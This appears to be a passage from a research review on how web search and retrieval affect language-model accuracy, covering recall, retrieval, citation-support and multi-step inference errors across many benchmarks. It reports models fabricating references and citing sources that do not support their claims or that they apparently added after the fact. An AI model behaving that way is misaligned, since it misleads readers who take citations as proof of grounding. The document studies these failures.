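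How often a model declines to answer also affects how much search appears to help. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions when asked without further instructions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. For a model like Haiku, search would raise accuracy mostly by replacing "I don't know" with an answer, which is useful but removes few errors because the model made few without search.

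### Rare facts and well-known facts

If a model would answer a question correctly from memory, retrieval can't improve the answer and might spoil it. If the model would have failed, retrieval can only help. The overall effect on accuracy is therefore

change = (1 − k) × g − k × h

Here k is the share of questions the model already answers correctly, g is the share of the remaining questions that retrieval corrects, and h is the share of correct answers that retrieval makes wrong. Suppose g is 60% and h is 5%. If the model knows 20% of obscure facts, retrieval raises its accuracy on them by 47 points. With an equally good search system, accuracy on famous facts falls by almost 2 points if the model already knows 95% of them.

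In *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?*, Maekawa, Iso and colleagues (2024) studied this effect with WiTQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia facts of varying popularity, each with a supporting passage. Larger models recalled popular facts well, and retrieval did not consistently improve their answers. For rare pairings of an entity and a relation, the models did worse than the retrievers. Recall depended on how common the particular fact was, since models could retain popular relations even for less common entities. A model might know an obscure novelist's nationality but not the novelist's school. Maekawa and colleagues used this finding to build a system that relies on the model's memory for common facts and searches for rare ones.

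Rarity is a bigger problem for a model's memory than for search, because search needs only one page that states the fact. An unusual name can make that page easier to find, because keyword search gives more weight to rare words. But search can't find the page if it isn't in the index. In Pandey (2026), *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, a collection covering about 2% of English Wikipedia yielded no answer to any of 500 questions about obscure entities.

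Leading models store most rare facts but struggle to recall them, so reasoning before answering can narrow the accuracy gap between rare and popular facts. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning helps most with rare facts, though Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 still fail on 11–12% of all facts tested. Search should therefore help a model that reasons first less than it helped the models of 2024. The study did not include retrieval, so it doesn't show whether search still worsens answers about popular facts.

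Current assistants can avoid that harm by deciding when to search. Pathirage and Srijomkwan also asked 200 questions with widely known answers, and each of the five models answered at least 98.5% correctly from memory. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on two of these questions, but on 90–92% of the news questions. Mistral Small searched on only 39 of 191 news questions. It answered 38 of those correctly and declined to answer 90 of the other 152. The prompt told both Mistral Small and Grok 4 Fast to search only for current information or obscure facts, so that instruction alone doesn't explain why Mistral Small searched so rarely. GPT-5 mini didn't receive the instruction because of a programming mistake.

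Whether a model searches also depends on how the question is worded. More than half of the news questions contained a cue such as a year or the word "recent". On questions without such a cue, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast did noticeably worse on a measure that rewards searching and then answering correctly. When a model has search available but skips a search it needed and answers wrongly, it makes an ordinary recall error.

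### Failed searches and unopened pages

When a model does search, the most common problem is failing to find the right page. Suzgun and colleagues attribute over 70% of the chatbots' errors to retrieving the wrong source or nothing relevant. When a chatbot did retrieve a correct source, it almost always extracted the right answer. Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79%, compared with 89–91% in the other regions. The chatbots answered Hindi questions with citations to English Wikipedia more often than to any Hindi news outlet, and the English sources gave different details. Such retrieval errors would probably be more common for news outlets that search engines index less thoroughly than the BBC.

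A search can also find the right page without the model reading it. Search engines return links with short extracts, and the model has to open a page to see the rest. In one test, GPT-5.6 Luna had to check whether Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive. It searched once, opened none of the 18 results and confirmed the claim, citing an outdated article on PayPal's own site. Enrique Lores had taken over five months earlier.

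Luna relied on snippets alone in 54% of the cases where it searched with its usual tool. When Walters and colleagues gave seven model configurations the same search results, answers based only on snippets were out of date 6.4% of the time, versus 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened. This doesn't prove that opening pages prevents errors, because the questions in the two groups may have differed.

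An oracle test, which puts the needed page in the prompt, gives stronger evidence. Gemma-4-31b, an open model, accepted outdated claims about footballers in 14 of 50 cases when it had to find the page itself, but in none when the page was supplied. Its failures were therefore retrieval errors, because the needed passage had never entered its context. The smaller Qwen3-8B made 16 errors in 49 cases when it had to find the page, and still made 8 when the page was supplied. Those eight were inference errors, because the page was already in the prompt.

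Walters and colleagues traced similar failures inside Qwen3-8B, using prompts that stated a player's old club and included the current Wikipedia page. The model processes text in successive layers, and the researchers estimated which club ranked highest at each one. In failed cases, the new club ranked highest for part of the upper layers but fell behind the old one by the end, so the page had influenced the prediction without determining the answer.

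Users can also cause errors by misremembering a detail. When Suzgun and colleagues put subtle false premises into their questions, models that had scored 88–96% fell to 19–70%. If the false detail leads the search to an irrelevant page, the result is a retrieval error. If the model finds a page that contradicts the premise but accepts the premise anyway, it makes an inference error.

### Passages that do not contain the answer

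A search often returns a relevant passage that doesn't contain the full answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if it contains the information needed for a definite and plausible answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

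Joren and colleagues tested models on three question sets, two of which included multi-hop questions. Retrieval raised accuracy, but it also made the models less likely to abstain:

| Model | Abstained without retrieval | Abstained with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Some of this decline is welcome, since a model that has found the answer should give it. But the models also gave many wrong answers when the passages were insufficient. For example, if a passage includes only the date when states signed CITES, March 1973, a model could wrongly give that as the date the treaty entered into force.

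Such a mistake is a retrieval error followed by an inference error. The model should conclude from that text that the date is still unknown, but it treats the text as settling the question. The model would avoid the mistake if better search supplied the date or if better reasoning led it to abstain.

The strongest models Joren and colleagues tested correctly answered 35–62% of questions for which their passages were insufficient, sometimes by guessing and sometimes by combining a passage with their parametric knowledge. Requiring a model to abstain from all such questions would therefore be too strict. The researchers instead used both the sufficiency of the passages and the model's confidence to decide when it should answer, which raised the share of its answers that were correct by 2–10%.

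Newer models may be better at abstaining. With search, GPT-5 mini answered 83% of Pathirage and Srijomkwan's news questions correctly and declined to answer 14%, so about 3% of its responses were wrong. Grok 4 Fast was wrong about 1% of the time. However, abstaining was easy because every question listed "not enough information" as an option, which ordinary users' questions do not.

### Small models that ignore the passage

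Retrieval is especially attractive for small models, which can run on phones and personal computers but remember few facts. Pandey tested whether they can use what a search returns. The main experiment gave four models of 360 million to 7 billion weights a passage containing the answer to each of 756 questions. On questions the largest model could not answer from memory, it gave the expected answer only 14.6% of the time. On questions it had answered correctly from memory, it answered 42% incorrectly when given the passage.

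With passages from a real search system, the same model gained 8 points on the 81.5% of questions it couldn't answer without them and lost 51 points on the 18.5% it could. By the formula above, it lost about 3 points overall.

Pandey sorted the 2,588 failures in which the prompt contained the answer. In 61–100% of them, depending on the model, the response had no meaningful overlap with the passage. One model, asked which country the Jutland Peninsula is in, called it "a large body of water". Other responses picked the wrong name from the passage, such as Liam Neeson for the director of *Schindler's List*. The 7-billion-weight model refused to answer in 24% of its failures.

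If the passage supported the answer, these are inference errors, although "failure to read" describes most of them better. But the experiment required only that a passage contain the words of the answer. A passage can mention Andrew Lloyd Webber without saying who wrote *The Phantom of the Opera*, and a model is right not to answer from it. Some of this supposed oracle evidence was probably insufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition, especially for the half of the original question set that came from a multi-hop benchmark. Strict scoring also lowered the result, since accepting longer answers that contained the right one would raise the 14.6% to about 21%.

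Size alone doesn't explain the result. Qwen3-8B, only slightly larger than Pandey's biggest local model, answered 85.8% of Walters and colleagues' open questions correctly with search. The two studies used different questions and scoring, and Pandey ran the local models in a compressed form that may have weakened them. Small models can use retrieved facts, but developers can't assume that every small model will.

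### How far search removes recall errors

GPT-5-thinking did not correctly answer 45% of SimpleQA questions without search, compared with 4.9% with search. For Luna, search reduced the share of wrong answers about recently changed facts from 77% to 6.5%. In both cases, search eliminated about nine-tenths of the failures. Grounding therefore comes close to fixing factual errors when a capable model needs a single fact and can find a page that contains it.

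The claim is less accurate when it covers everything a user would call a factual error. Many of the remaining false answers come from failed searches, and they may cite a source that doesn't support them. A false document can also lead the model to give a wrong answer when it would otherwise have given the right one. Even for a single fact, the model has to identify when it needs to search, open the right page and detect when that page doesn't answer the question. Those steps depend on its reasoning, so better documents alone cannot bring r close to 1.

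## Whether cited sources support the claims

A citation raises three separate questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the model relied on it. A chatbot that correctly says the wildlife trade treaty CITES took effect in 1975 may link to a page that doesn't exist, or to a real page that doesn't state the date (a support error). Even if the page does state it, the model may have produced the date from its weights and added the link afterward because the page matched.

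Search helps establish whether a cited source exists, just as it helps establish a date, because a title either appears in an index or doesn't. Checking whether the source supports the claim takes some inference, since someone has to compare the claim with the text. It is harder still to establish whether the model relied on the source, because that depends on how the model produced the sentence, which a reader can't see in the sentence or the source.

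### Fabricated references

A model without search must recall which authors, title and journal belong together, an arbitrary fact like a birthday. It may invent a reference entirely or cite a real paper with wrong details. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a published paper on urinary-diversion surgery in which 18 of the 30 references were fabricated.

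*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how common fabricated references have become. The researchers searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in two bibliographic databases and then in Google Scholar. Some genuine references can't be found this way, for instance because software has garbled the title or because the work is not in any database. The rate of references that couldn't be found was steady until ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so the researchers count only the later increase above that rate as fabricated.

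By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references in preprints on physics, mathematics and computing, 0.21% in biology preprints, 0.27% in published biomedical articles, and 1.91% in working papers on social science and law. Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 fabricated references in these collections for 2025, assuming the trend continued to the end of the year.

Subtracting the earlier rate matters because an audit's own errors can look like fabricated citations. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced to any source. A later version corrects this and explains that extracting text from PDFs can drop a space from the middle of a genuine identifier, making it look invented. Subtracting a baseline removes such errors from the estimate if they are about equally frequent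 each year.

Most of the increase in fabricated references came from papers in which only a small share of the references had no match. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) describes the same pattern at computational linguistics conferences, where the number of papers with a fabricated reference rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025. Peer review catches few fabricated references. When Zhao and colleagues traced biology preprints to their published versions, 85.3% of the fabricated references remained.

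Looking up the title would have exposed nearly all of these references, so grounding should be able to remove this error. Yet the steepest rise in such references began in mid-2024, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI search and research assistants, which automate citation, may have contributed. The audit doesn't show which tool produced which reference, so the rise may instead have come from authors using models more, often without search. Lookup may also become less reliable, because Google Scholar now lists some nonexistent works that other papers have cited.

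### A controlled test of citations

Fan and colleagues compared models with and without search on the same questions. Their benchmark, HALLUHARD, has 950 opening questions, 250 each in law, research and medicine and 200 in coding. Most of the legal questions come from an earlier study of legal research products. One is whether a witness may testify that, the night before an alleged assault, the defendant spoke of going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. The research questions come from the abstracts of scientific papers, half of them obscure and half with more than 1,000 citations. The medical questions come from published guidelines. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. The prompts require a citation for every factual claim.

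For law, research and medicine, Fan and colleagues sampled 100 opening questions per subject and up to five claims per response, which gives at most 1,500 claims for each model and subject. An automatic judge built on GPT-5-mini searches for each cited source, opens the full text where it can, including PDFs, and checks the reference and the content separately. The reference passes only if the source exists and every detail in the citation is right, and the content passes only if the source supports the entire claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. Coding answers rarely cite sources, so for those the judge looks for packages, functions and arguments that don't exist, and a single one fails the whole response.

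To test the judge, two postgraduate students labeled more than 120 claims from ten responses to research questions. The judge agreed with their consensus 97.0% of the time on whether references existed and 87.9% of the time on whether they supported the content. The students agreed with each other 93.5% and 92.5% of the time, respectively. The figures for support are therefore less reliable than those for existence, but judge error could explain differences of 20 points or more only if the judge made mistakes much more often with search than without.

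The table gives the share of claims (or, for coding, of responses) that failed.

| Subject | GPT-5.2-thinking | With search | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medicine | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |

Search helped both models a great deal in research and medicine, but it did nothing for GPT-5.2-thinking in law. The two-point increase there is probably noise, since raising the model's reasoning effort from low to medium, without search, changed the rate by almost five points. A third of the model's legal claims failed, so search had plenty of errors to correct, even though the model may have already known the leading cases and statutes, which many documents quote.

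These models date from late 2025, and newer ones probably do better. Without search, the average failure rate across the four subjects fell from 71.8% for GPT-5 to 58.8% for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released four months later.

### Support errors that survive search

Fan and colleagues also report the two verdicts separately for the research questions. With search, reference failures fell from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5. Content failures fell proportionally less, from 73.8% to 51.6% and from 83.9% to 29.5%.

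Even these content figures overstate how well search prevented support errors. A nonexistent paper can't support a claim, so a claim that cites one usually fails both the reference check and the content check, and removing the fake reference also removes a content failure. Subtracting the reference failures from the total failures isolates the support errors, which are claims that cite a real source correctly but go beyond it or contradict it.

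| Research questions | Bad reference | Genuine source, claim unsupported | Passed both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| With search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| With search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |

By this calculation, search eliminated about four-fifths of the bad references for both models, but GPT-5.2-thinking made support errors in almost as many of its claims as before. It cited genuine sources for many more claims with search, even though the share of those citations that failed to support the claim fell from 66% to 49%. For Opus 4.5, the share fell from 74% to 24%.

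A reader who tested GPT-5.2-thinking's links would therefore find that nearly all of them worked, even though almost half of its claims went beyond their sources. Zhao and colleagues likewise think that citations of real papers that don't support the claim are more common than invented titles, and harder to detect. Software can check that a title exists by looking it up in an index, but there is no complete index of the claims that papers make.

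### Missing access, overreach and misreading

A support error can have several causes, and they bear differently on the view that grounding fixes only factual errors. The model may never have seen the relevant part of the source, and so lacked a premise. Or it may have read the source and made an inference error, either by claiming more than the source states, such as extending a result from one clinical trial to all patients, or by misreading a passage.

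Fan and colleagues point to lack of access to the full text as a major cause in the research questions. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links their search returned. They add that a paper's title appears in many places online, while its detailed findings often appear only in the full text. So a search that returns the title and a short extract is enough to correct the reference, but the model still has to supply the details from its weights. The citation suggests that the model read the paper, although the claim is no better grounded than it would be without search.

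Differences in access to sources may also explain much of the gap between the two models. GPT-5.2-thinking retrieved research papers more often, while Opus 4.5 cited far more encyclopedic sources, which are usually ordinary web pages. If access explains the gap, Opus 4.5's lower error rate doesn't show that it reads more carefully. The benchmark also doesn't penalize citing an encyclopedia article for a claim about a study, though the article may be a weaker source than the study itself.

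The strict scoring raises the count of support errors. If a sentence makes three points and the source supports only two, the judge fails the whole claim, though a lenient reader might accept it. The judge also works from excerpts of roughly 1,500 words, so it can miss a supporting passage elsewhere in a long paper.

An oracle test that put the full text of each cited paper in the model's context would show how many of these errors occur because the model can't access the text. Fan and colleagues varied search but not access to the full text, so their results can't separate those errors from the rest. Better document tools might remove much of the 46%, so it shouldn't be read as a measure of faulty reasoning.

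### Errors that return in later turns

In law, research and medicine, failure rates rose from one turn to the next. Fan and colleagues argue that the models were building on their own mistakes, because the context at each turn contains the whole conversation so far. A reference invented in the first answer then becomes part of the model's input for the second, much as a retrieved passage would.

Without search, GPT-5.2 repeated in later turns 34 of the 166 incorrect references from its first answers to the research questions, or about 20%. GPT-5.2-thinking repeated 12.5% of its incorrect references and Opus 4.5 repeated 4%, also without search. This repetition is modest and may not account for the whole rise. Follow-up questions can also require finer details, which a model is less likely to know.

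In coding, by contrast, failure rates fell as conversations went on. These conversations tended to narrow from building a program to fixing one function, which left the model less room to make things up. The effect of conversation length on reliability seems to depend on whether the later questions demand new facts.

### Whether the model used the source

A source can support a claim without having influenced it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document that says so. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have answered from its parametric knowledge and then cited a document that agreed, which the paper calls post-rationalization. The output is the same either way. Post-rationalization can also lead the model to cite a page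 that doesn't support the claim, such as a page about Berlin's nightlife chosen because it contains the word "Berlin".

Under one definition, a citation is faithful if the system retrieved the cited document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement. Systems that add citations to finished text fail the third condition by design, even when the citations are accurate.

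No one can observe the causal condition directly, so Wallat and colleagues tested something that should follow from it. If a model cites the documents it used, adding an irrelevant document shouldn't change its citations. They gave Command R+, a Cohere model trained to answer from retrieved documents, real search questions with five Wikipedia passages each. They took a short cited statement from each answer, typically two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", pasted it at the end of a different document, and asked the question again.

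The model repeated the original statement in 63–70% of cases. In those cases, it cited the altered document 12% of the time when the document was random, 57% when it was relevant to the question but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had previously cited it for something else. A bare phrase at the end of a page doesn't support a claim, so the model seems to have chosen many citations by matching words.

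Wallat and colleagues conclude that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, which is more than their experiment can establish. The figure measures how often the model cited a document containing a planted phrase, and the model may have cited unaltered documents for better reasons. They acknowledge that planting the phrase may also have changed how the model arrived at its answer. They tested only one compressed model and call for tests on others.

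A more direct test would change the fact itself. An experimenter could replace 1975 with 1976 in the passage about CITES and ask the model when the convention entered into force. A model that used the passage should answer 1976, or at least point out a conflict with what it learned in training. If it still answered 1975 and cited the altered passage, the citation would be neither correct nor faithful.

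Whether the model relied on a cited source hardly matters to a reader who opens the source and finds the claim there, because the claim is as well supported as if the model had copied it. It matters more to an operator who corrects a document and expects the answers to change. It also matters to readers who can't easily judge support for themselves, for instance in a long legal or medical text, and who take the citation as a sign that the model worked from the document.

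### Readers' trust in citations

Citations protect readers from claims that the cited sources don't support only if someone checks them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask their own questions on a website that returned short answers from ChatGPT. Depending on the group, the answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw links from a web search for the answer's text, and others saw links the researchers picked at random from searches for other people's questions.

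On a scale from 1 to 10, participants rated their trust in answers without citations at 7.73 on average. The average rose to 8.10 with one citation and 8.17 with five, but the difference between those two was not statistically significant. Participants trusted answers with random links less than answers with relevant ones. After adjusting for age, education and other traits, Ding and colleagues estimate that a citation added 0.39 points, and that this gain was 0.27 points smaller when the link was random.

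The study concludes that even random citations increase trust, but the remaining gain of about 0.13 points is not much larger than the uncertainty in either estimate. The stronger result is that relevant links raised trust even though nobody had checked that they supported the answers. The website found the links only after ChatGPT had written its text.

Participants checked the citations on fewer than 10% of the answers that had them, and checking meant only hovering over the citation number to see the web address. When they checked a random link, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations. Hovering can expose an obviously irrelevant link, but not a typical support error, where the address looks right and the reader has to open the page and compare it with the claim.

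## Multi-step inference when the needed evidence is supplied

An answer can be wrong even when all its citations are accurate, because the model may combine true premises incorrectly. According to the common view, grounding doesn't fix these inference errors. Researchers can test this directly by giving the model oracle evidence, meaning all the evidence it needs to answer the question.

### An early test with small models

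BehnamGhader, Miret and Reddy (2022), in *Can Retriever-Augmented Language Models Reason?*, used science questions that can be answered only by combining several sentences. One question is what type of body Phobos is. The answer, a moon, can be inferred from three sentences stating that Phobos orbits Mars, Mars is a kind of planet, and moons orbit planets. (The inference is plausible rather than strict, since artificial satellites orbit planets too.) A retriever that looks for sentences similar to the question easily finds the first, but it may rank a sentence about how Phobos got its name above the other two, which don't mention Phobos.

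For each of 340 questions, the system had to choose from up to 25 sentences, of which up to 12 were necessary. The retriever missed at least one necessary sentence nearly 85% of the time, and Flan-T5, a small open model from Google, answered only 19% of those questions correctly. Most failures therefore followed a retrieval error, but even when the retriever found every necessary sentence, the model answered only 34% of the questions correctly.

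The largest Flan-T5 scored 59.7 out of 100 when one supplied sentence stated the answer and 51.8 when it had to combine sentences. The need for inference lowered its score by about 8 points, far less than the 40 it lost when no inference was needed. These scores exaggerate the model's weakness, because the scoring compared the words of each answer with those of a reference answer. BehnamGhader and colleagues read 50 answers that Flan-T5 gave when one sentence stated the answer, and 32% were correct but scored poorly because of their wording.

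### Concepts, documents and distractors

Current models are much stronger, so a useful test needs harder inferences. The *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (DeR²) takes them from theoretical papers published between 2023 and 2025. ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of TikTok's parent company, released it in February 2026 with M-A-P, a nonprofit research community.

Doctoral students turned each paper's main question into a problem with a single answer that is easy to check. They wrote out the solution and listed the concepts it needs, meaning theorems, formulas and other general knowledge but not experimental results. They then assembled a library, averaging 6.5 documents, from the paper's references. Some documents contain the concepts, and the others are distractors on the same topic. Reviewers checked that no document gives away the answer.

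Fourteen models attempted the problems without web search in four conditions: with the question alone, with the list of concepts, with the relevant documents, and with the relevant documents plus distractors. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over two runs, for three pairs of older and newer models and for all fourteen models.

| Model | Question alone | With concepts | With relevant documents | With distractors added |
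|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 59.8 | 81.4 | 66.9 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.8 | 83.8 | 71.4 | 71.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0 | 78.5 | 66.6 | 51.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.2 | 80.9 | 68.3 | 53.7 |
| Doubao 1.6 | 50.6 | 70.8 | 59.4 | 43.3 |
| Doubao 1.8 | 52.3 | 74.3 | 64.8 | 52.0 |
| Average of all 14 | 55.9 | 75.4 | 62.9 | 51.2 |

The list of concepts raised accuracy by 19.5 points on average. If a theorem and its conditions count as a premise, this gain came mostly from correcting recall errors. But the models still got a quarter of the problems wrong when given every concept, and GPT-5.2, the best model, got 16% wrong. Those failures are mainly inference errors, which is consistent with the common view.

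The relevant documents contained the same concepts but raised scores by an average of only 7 points over the question alone, about a third of the gain from the list. Every model improved with these documents. When the full library added the distractors, twelve of the fourteen models scored lower than with no documents.

The two exceptions were Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2. With the full library, GPT-5.1 fell from 59.8% to 57.0%, while its direct successor, GPT-5.2, rose from 65.8% to 71.1%. The distractors lowered GPT-5.1's score by almost 10 points and GPT-5.2's by only 0.3, although the two models were just 2.4 points apart when they had the list of concepts. So a developer can nearly eliminate the harm from distractors on this test from one version to the next. Newer models don't always avoid it, though, since Gemini 3 Pro lost more than 10 points when it received the full library.

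### How models fail with the right material

The researchers attribute some of the failures to models changing their approach when given documents. With only the question, a model relies on its own knowledge and may find a route to the answer. With documents in its context, it often drops that route and starts building a solution from the text, but doesn't finish it. This would explain why so many models did better without the library. But the scores alone aren't enough to confirm this, because a distractor that led the model to a wrong formula would also lower accuracy.

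In other failures, a model recognizes a concept but doesn't apply it. For example, a document might describe an algorithm, or a proof technique that introduces an auxiliary variable. The model restates the idea correctly but then uses a more familiar shortcut, reaching a wrong conclusion through steps that each look sensible. The researchers call these structural retrieval errors, but they are inference errors if the procedure was in the model's context.

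Models can also fail to coordinate several concepts, even when they have the complete list. They may use only some of the conditions, apply the concepts in the wrong order, or lose track of an intermediate result. Accuracy fell as the number of required concepts rose, including when the model was given all of them.

The *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* also compares the concepts that five models applied in their written solutions with those on the students' lists. The solutions contained about 28% of the needed concepts whether the models had the question alone, the relevant documents, or the full library, but 69% when they had the list. The documents hardly changed which of the listed concepts the models applied, which suggests that the models often didn't recognize what they needed in the text. The higher share with the list may partly reflect wording, because a model that has the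 list can repeat its terms. A solution can also be correct without following the students' approach.

### What the design builds in

The students kept a problem only if a model such as DeepSeek-R1 failed it three times out of three without the concepts. With them, the model normally had to succeed at least once and fail at least once. This rule excludes most problems where the concepts wouldn't help the model at all or would let it succeed every time. The 19.5-point gain and the quarter of answers that stayed wrong therefore can't serve as estimates for scientific questions in general.

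The rule was also supposed to make the problems unsolvable without the concepts, but the fourteen models solved 56% of them from the question alone. Some of these models are stronger than the trial models, and some may have trained on the source papers. Chance probably contributed too, because a model that solves a problem 30% of the time will fail three attempts in a row about a third of the time. Newer models could therefore solve many of the problems without using the evidence.

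Some of the evidence was also missing from the document conditions. A full library was too long for some models, so the researchers kept only the first and last 15,000 characters of any text longer than 30,000. A 20-page paper with 3,000 characters per page would lose half its text, possibly including the theorem the problem needs. If the theorem was cut, a model that failed would have lacked a premise. The cuts could explain part of the gap between the documents and the list of concepts. They probably don't explain the harm from distractors, since GPT-5.2 did almost equally well with and without them.

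Doubao 1.6, one of the fourteen models, graded the answers. It apparently did not favor itself, since it ranked near the bottom in most conditions, but grading errors could hide small differences between models. The drop from 62.9% to 51.2% when distractors are present is more robust than the gain from concepts, because the main selection rule didn't involve documents.

### Ninety-five retrieval failures and fifteen reasoning failures

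DeR² uses problems chosen for their difficult inferences, but in routine work, finding the evidence may matter more. *FinRCA-Bench* (Ghawate, 2026) tests this with 2,250 synthetic cases in which a company's payment records may not match its bank account. The model must name one of 15 causes, such as a duplicate invoice, or conclude that nothing is wrong. The relevant records are spread over 14 linked tables. Ghawate planted the errors and so knows which records reveal each one.

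GPT-5.6 Sol diagnosed 439 of these cases twice, with the same instructions but different search methods. An embedding search found less than 1% of the required records, because an entry that links an invoice to a payment may share almost no text with either. The model reported insufficient evidence in 428 cases, and its accuracy was 2%. A second method, which followed the recorded links between tables, found 78% of the required records and raised accuracy to 72%.

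For the second method, Ghawate sorted the diagnoses by whether the search had returned sufficient evidence. The table leaves out technical failures.

| Evidence | Correct | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 64 | 15 | 19% |
| Insufficient | 254 | 95 | 27% |

Ghawate counts 95 retrieval failures and 15 reasoning failures, and concludes that retrieval determines most of the system's performance. But retrieval failures outnumber reasoning failures largely because the search returned sufficient evidence in only 79 of 428 cases. The model was wrong in 19% of cases with sufficient evidence (15 of 79), compared with 27% of cases without it (95 of 349). If every case had come with sufficient evidence and the 19% rate had held, the model would have made about 81 errors instead of 110. On this calculation, better retrieval would have eliminated roughly a quarter of the errors, although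 Ghawate's count attributes 86% of them to retrieval.

The calculation assumes that the two groups of cases are otherwise alike, which they aren't. The search method could not reach the decisive evidence for three of the causes. One of these is a bank transaction missing from the company's own books. The evidence for it is partly the absence of a record, which no link can lead to. These three causes account for 69 of the 95 retrieval failures, and the model never diagnosed any of them correctly.

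Among the other causes, the model failed in only 26 of 280 cases with insufficient evidence (9%), half its failure rate with sufficient evidence. The extra records may have confused the model, or the cases with sufficient evidence may have involved harder causes. Ghawate's standard of sufficiency may also be stricter than a correct diagnosis requires, since the model diagnosed 254 cases correctly without sufficient evidence. The benchmark therefore shows that retrieval was decisive for three causes, but not that missing records explain the remaining errors.

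The 15 reasoning failures probably occurred on solvable cases. A conventional machine-learning classifier diagnosed 95% of the cases correctly, more than the language model did, although it had an advantage because Ghawate had designed its features around the possible causes.

### Longer chains of inference

A model that has the right document seldom fails at a single inference. *IMPLIRET* (Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tests such inferences. For example, a text might say that a Prada bag costs $2,000 and a Gucci bag is 20% cheaper, and the question asks which bag costs $1,600. Given only the relevant text, GPT-4.1 scored 88 out of 100 and o4-mini scored 93, but o4-mini's score fell to 56 when it also received 29 similar texts.

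Longer chains of lookups are harder, even for models from 2026. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) wrote 41 questions about a fictional investment firm's documents. For example, to say whether a fund may add to a holding, a model has to find the rules in force on the date of a meeting, the clause that limits the size of a holding, and the fund's current value. In one condition, the folder held only the documents needed for the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers by number of linked lookups.

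| Model | Two | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 93 | 76 | 67 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 96 | 90 | 67 |
| GLM-5.3 | 100 | 96 | 82 | 86 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 100 | 96 | 84 | 67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 89 | 88 | 57 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 100 | 85 | 85 | 55 |

These errors don't fit the assumption that every step has the same independent chance of success. Under that assumption, the average accuracy of 66% at five lookups would imply 92% per step and about 85% at two lookups, but the six models made no mistakes in 143 attempts at the two-lookup questions. Either each step becomes harder in a longer chain, or the longer questions are harder for other reasons.

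The figures for five lookups are imprecise because they rest on seven questions, which each model attempted three times. Sánchez assigned the number of lookups when designing the questions and did not prove that each lookup is necessary. The automatic grader rejected some correct answers because of their wording, such as an unexpected date format. A more tolerant check of this condition and a second one changed 46 verdicts from wrong to right. All 46 were on ten questions, so the corrections could noticeably change the results for a particular number of lookups.

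Some benchmarks do not separate the effect of the number of steps from that of distractors. In *CRiT-QA* (2026), GPT-4o's score falls from 52.8 on two-step questions to 36.5 on four-step questions, but each extra step also adds misleading passages. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that the type of question also affected how Llama-3.1-70B failed, independently of the number of steps.

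*Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) controlled the length of the reasoning more strictly. The researchers gave models a list of one-way links between numbered points and asked for a path from one point to another. The prompt contained every link, so the task needed no outside knowledge. They measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of steps ahead a systematic search must explore before it can tell which first move is right. In a second version, they turned the links into rules about invented properties, such as "anyone who is inesam is also appddi", and asked for the next step of a proof.

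Accuracy stayed high on short problems, then dropped abruptly as they got longer. On the path problems, the reasoning models' accuracy fell sharply at lookaheads of around 100 to 200, or sooner if there were many possible first moves, and eventually reached zero. On the proofs, the drop came at lookaheads of around 16 to 32. When the longest proofs offered two possible next steps, the models chose correctly about half the time, no better than guessing. The reasoning models rarely reached their output limits, so running out of space doesn't explain the drop.

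Rameshkumar and colleagues read 40 of DeepSeek-R1's failed attempts at very long path problems. In 20 of them, R1 wrongly reported that no path existed, usually because it overlooked a link in the prompt and then followed the wrong branch without further mistakes. In the other 20, it gave a wrong path, and in 16 of those it had invented a link. One early mistake could spoil an answer even when the later steps were consistent with it. Under the oracle-evidence test, these are inference errors.

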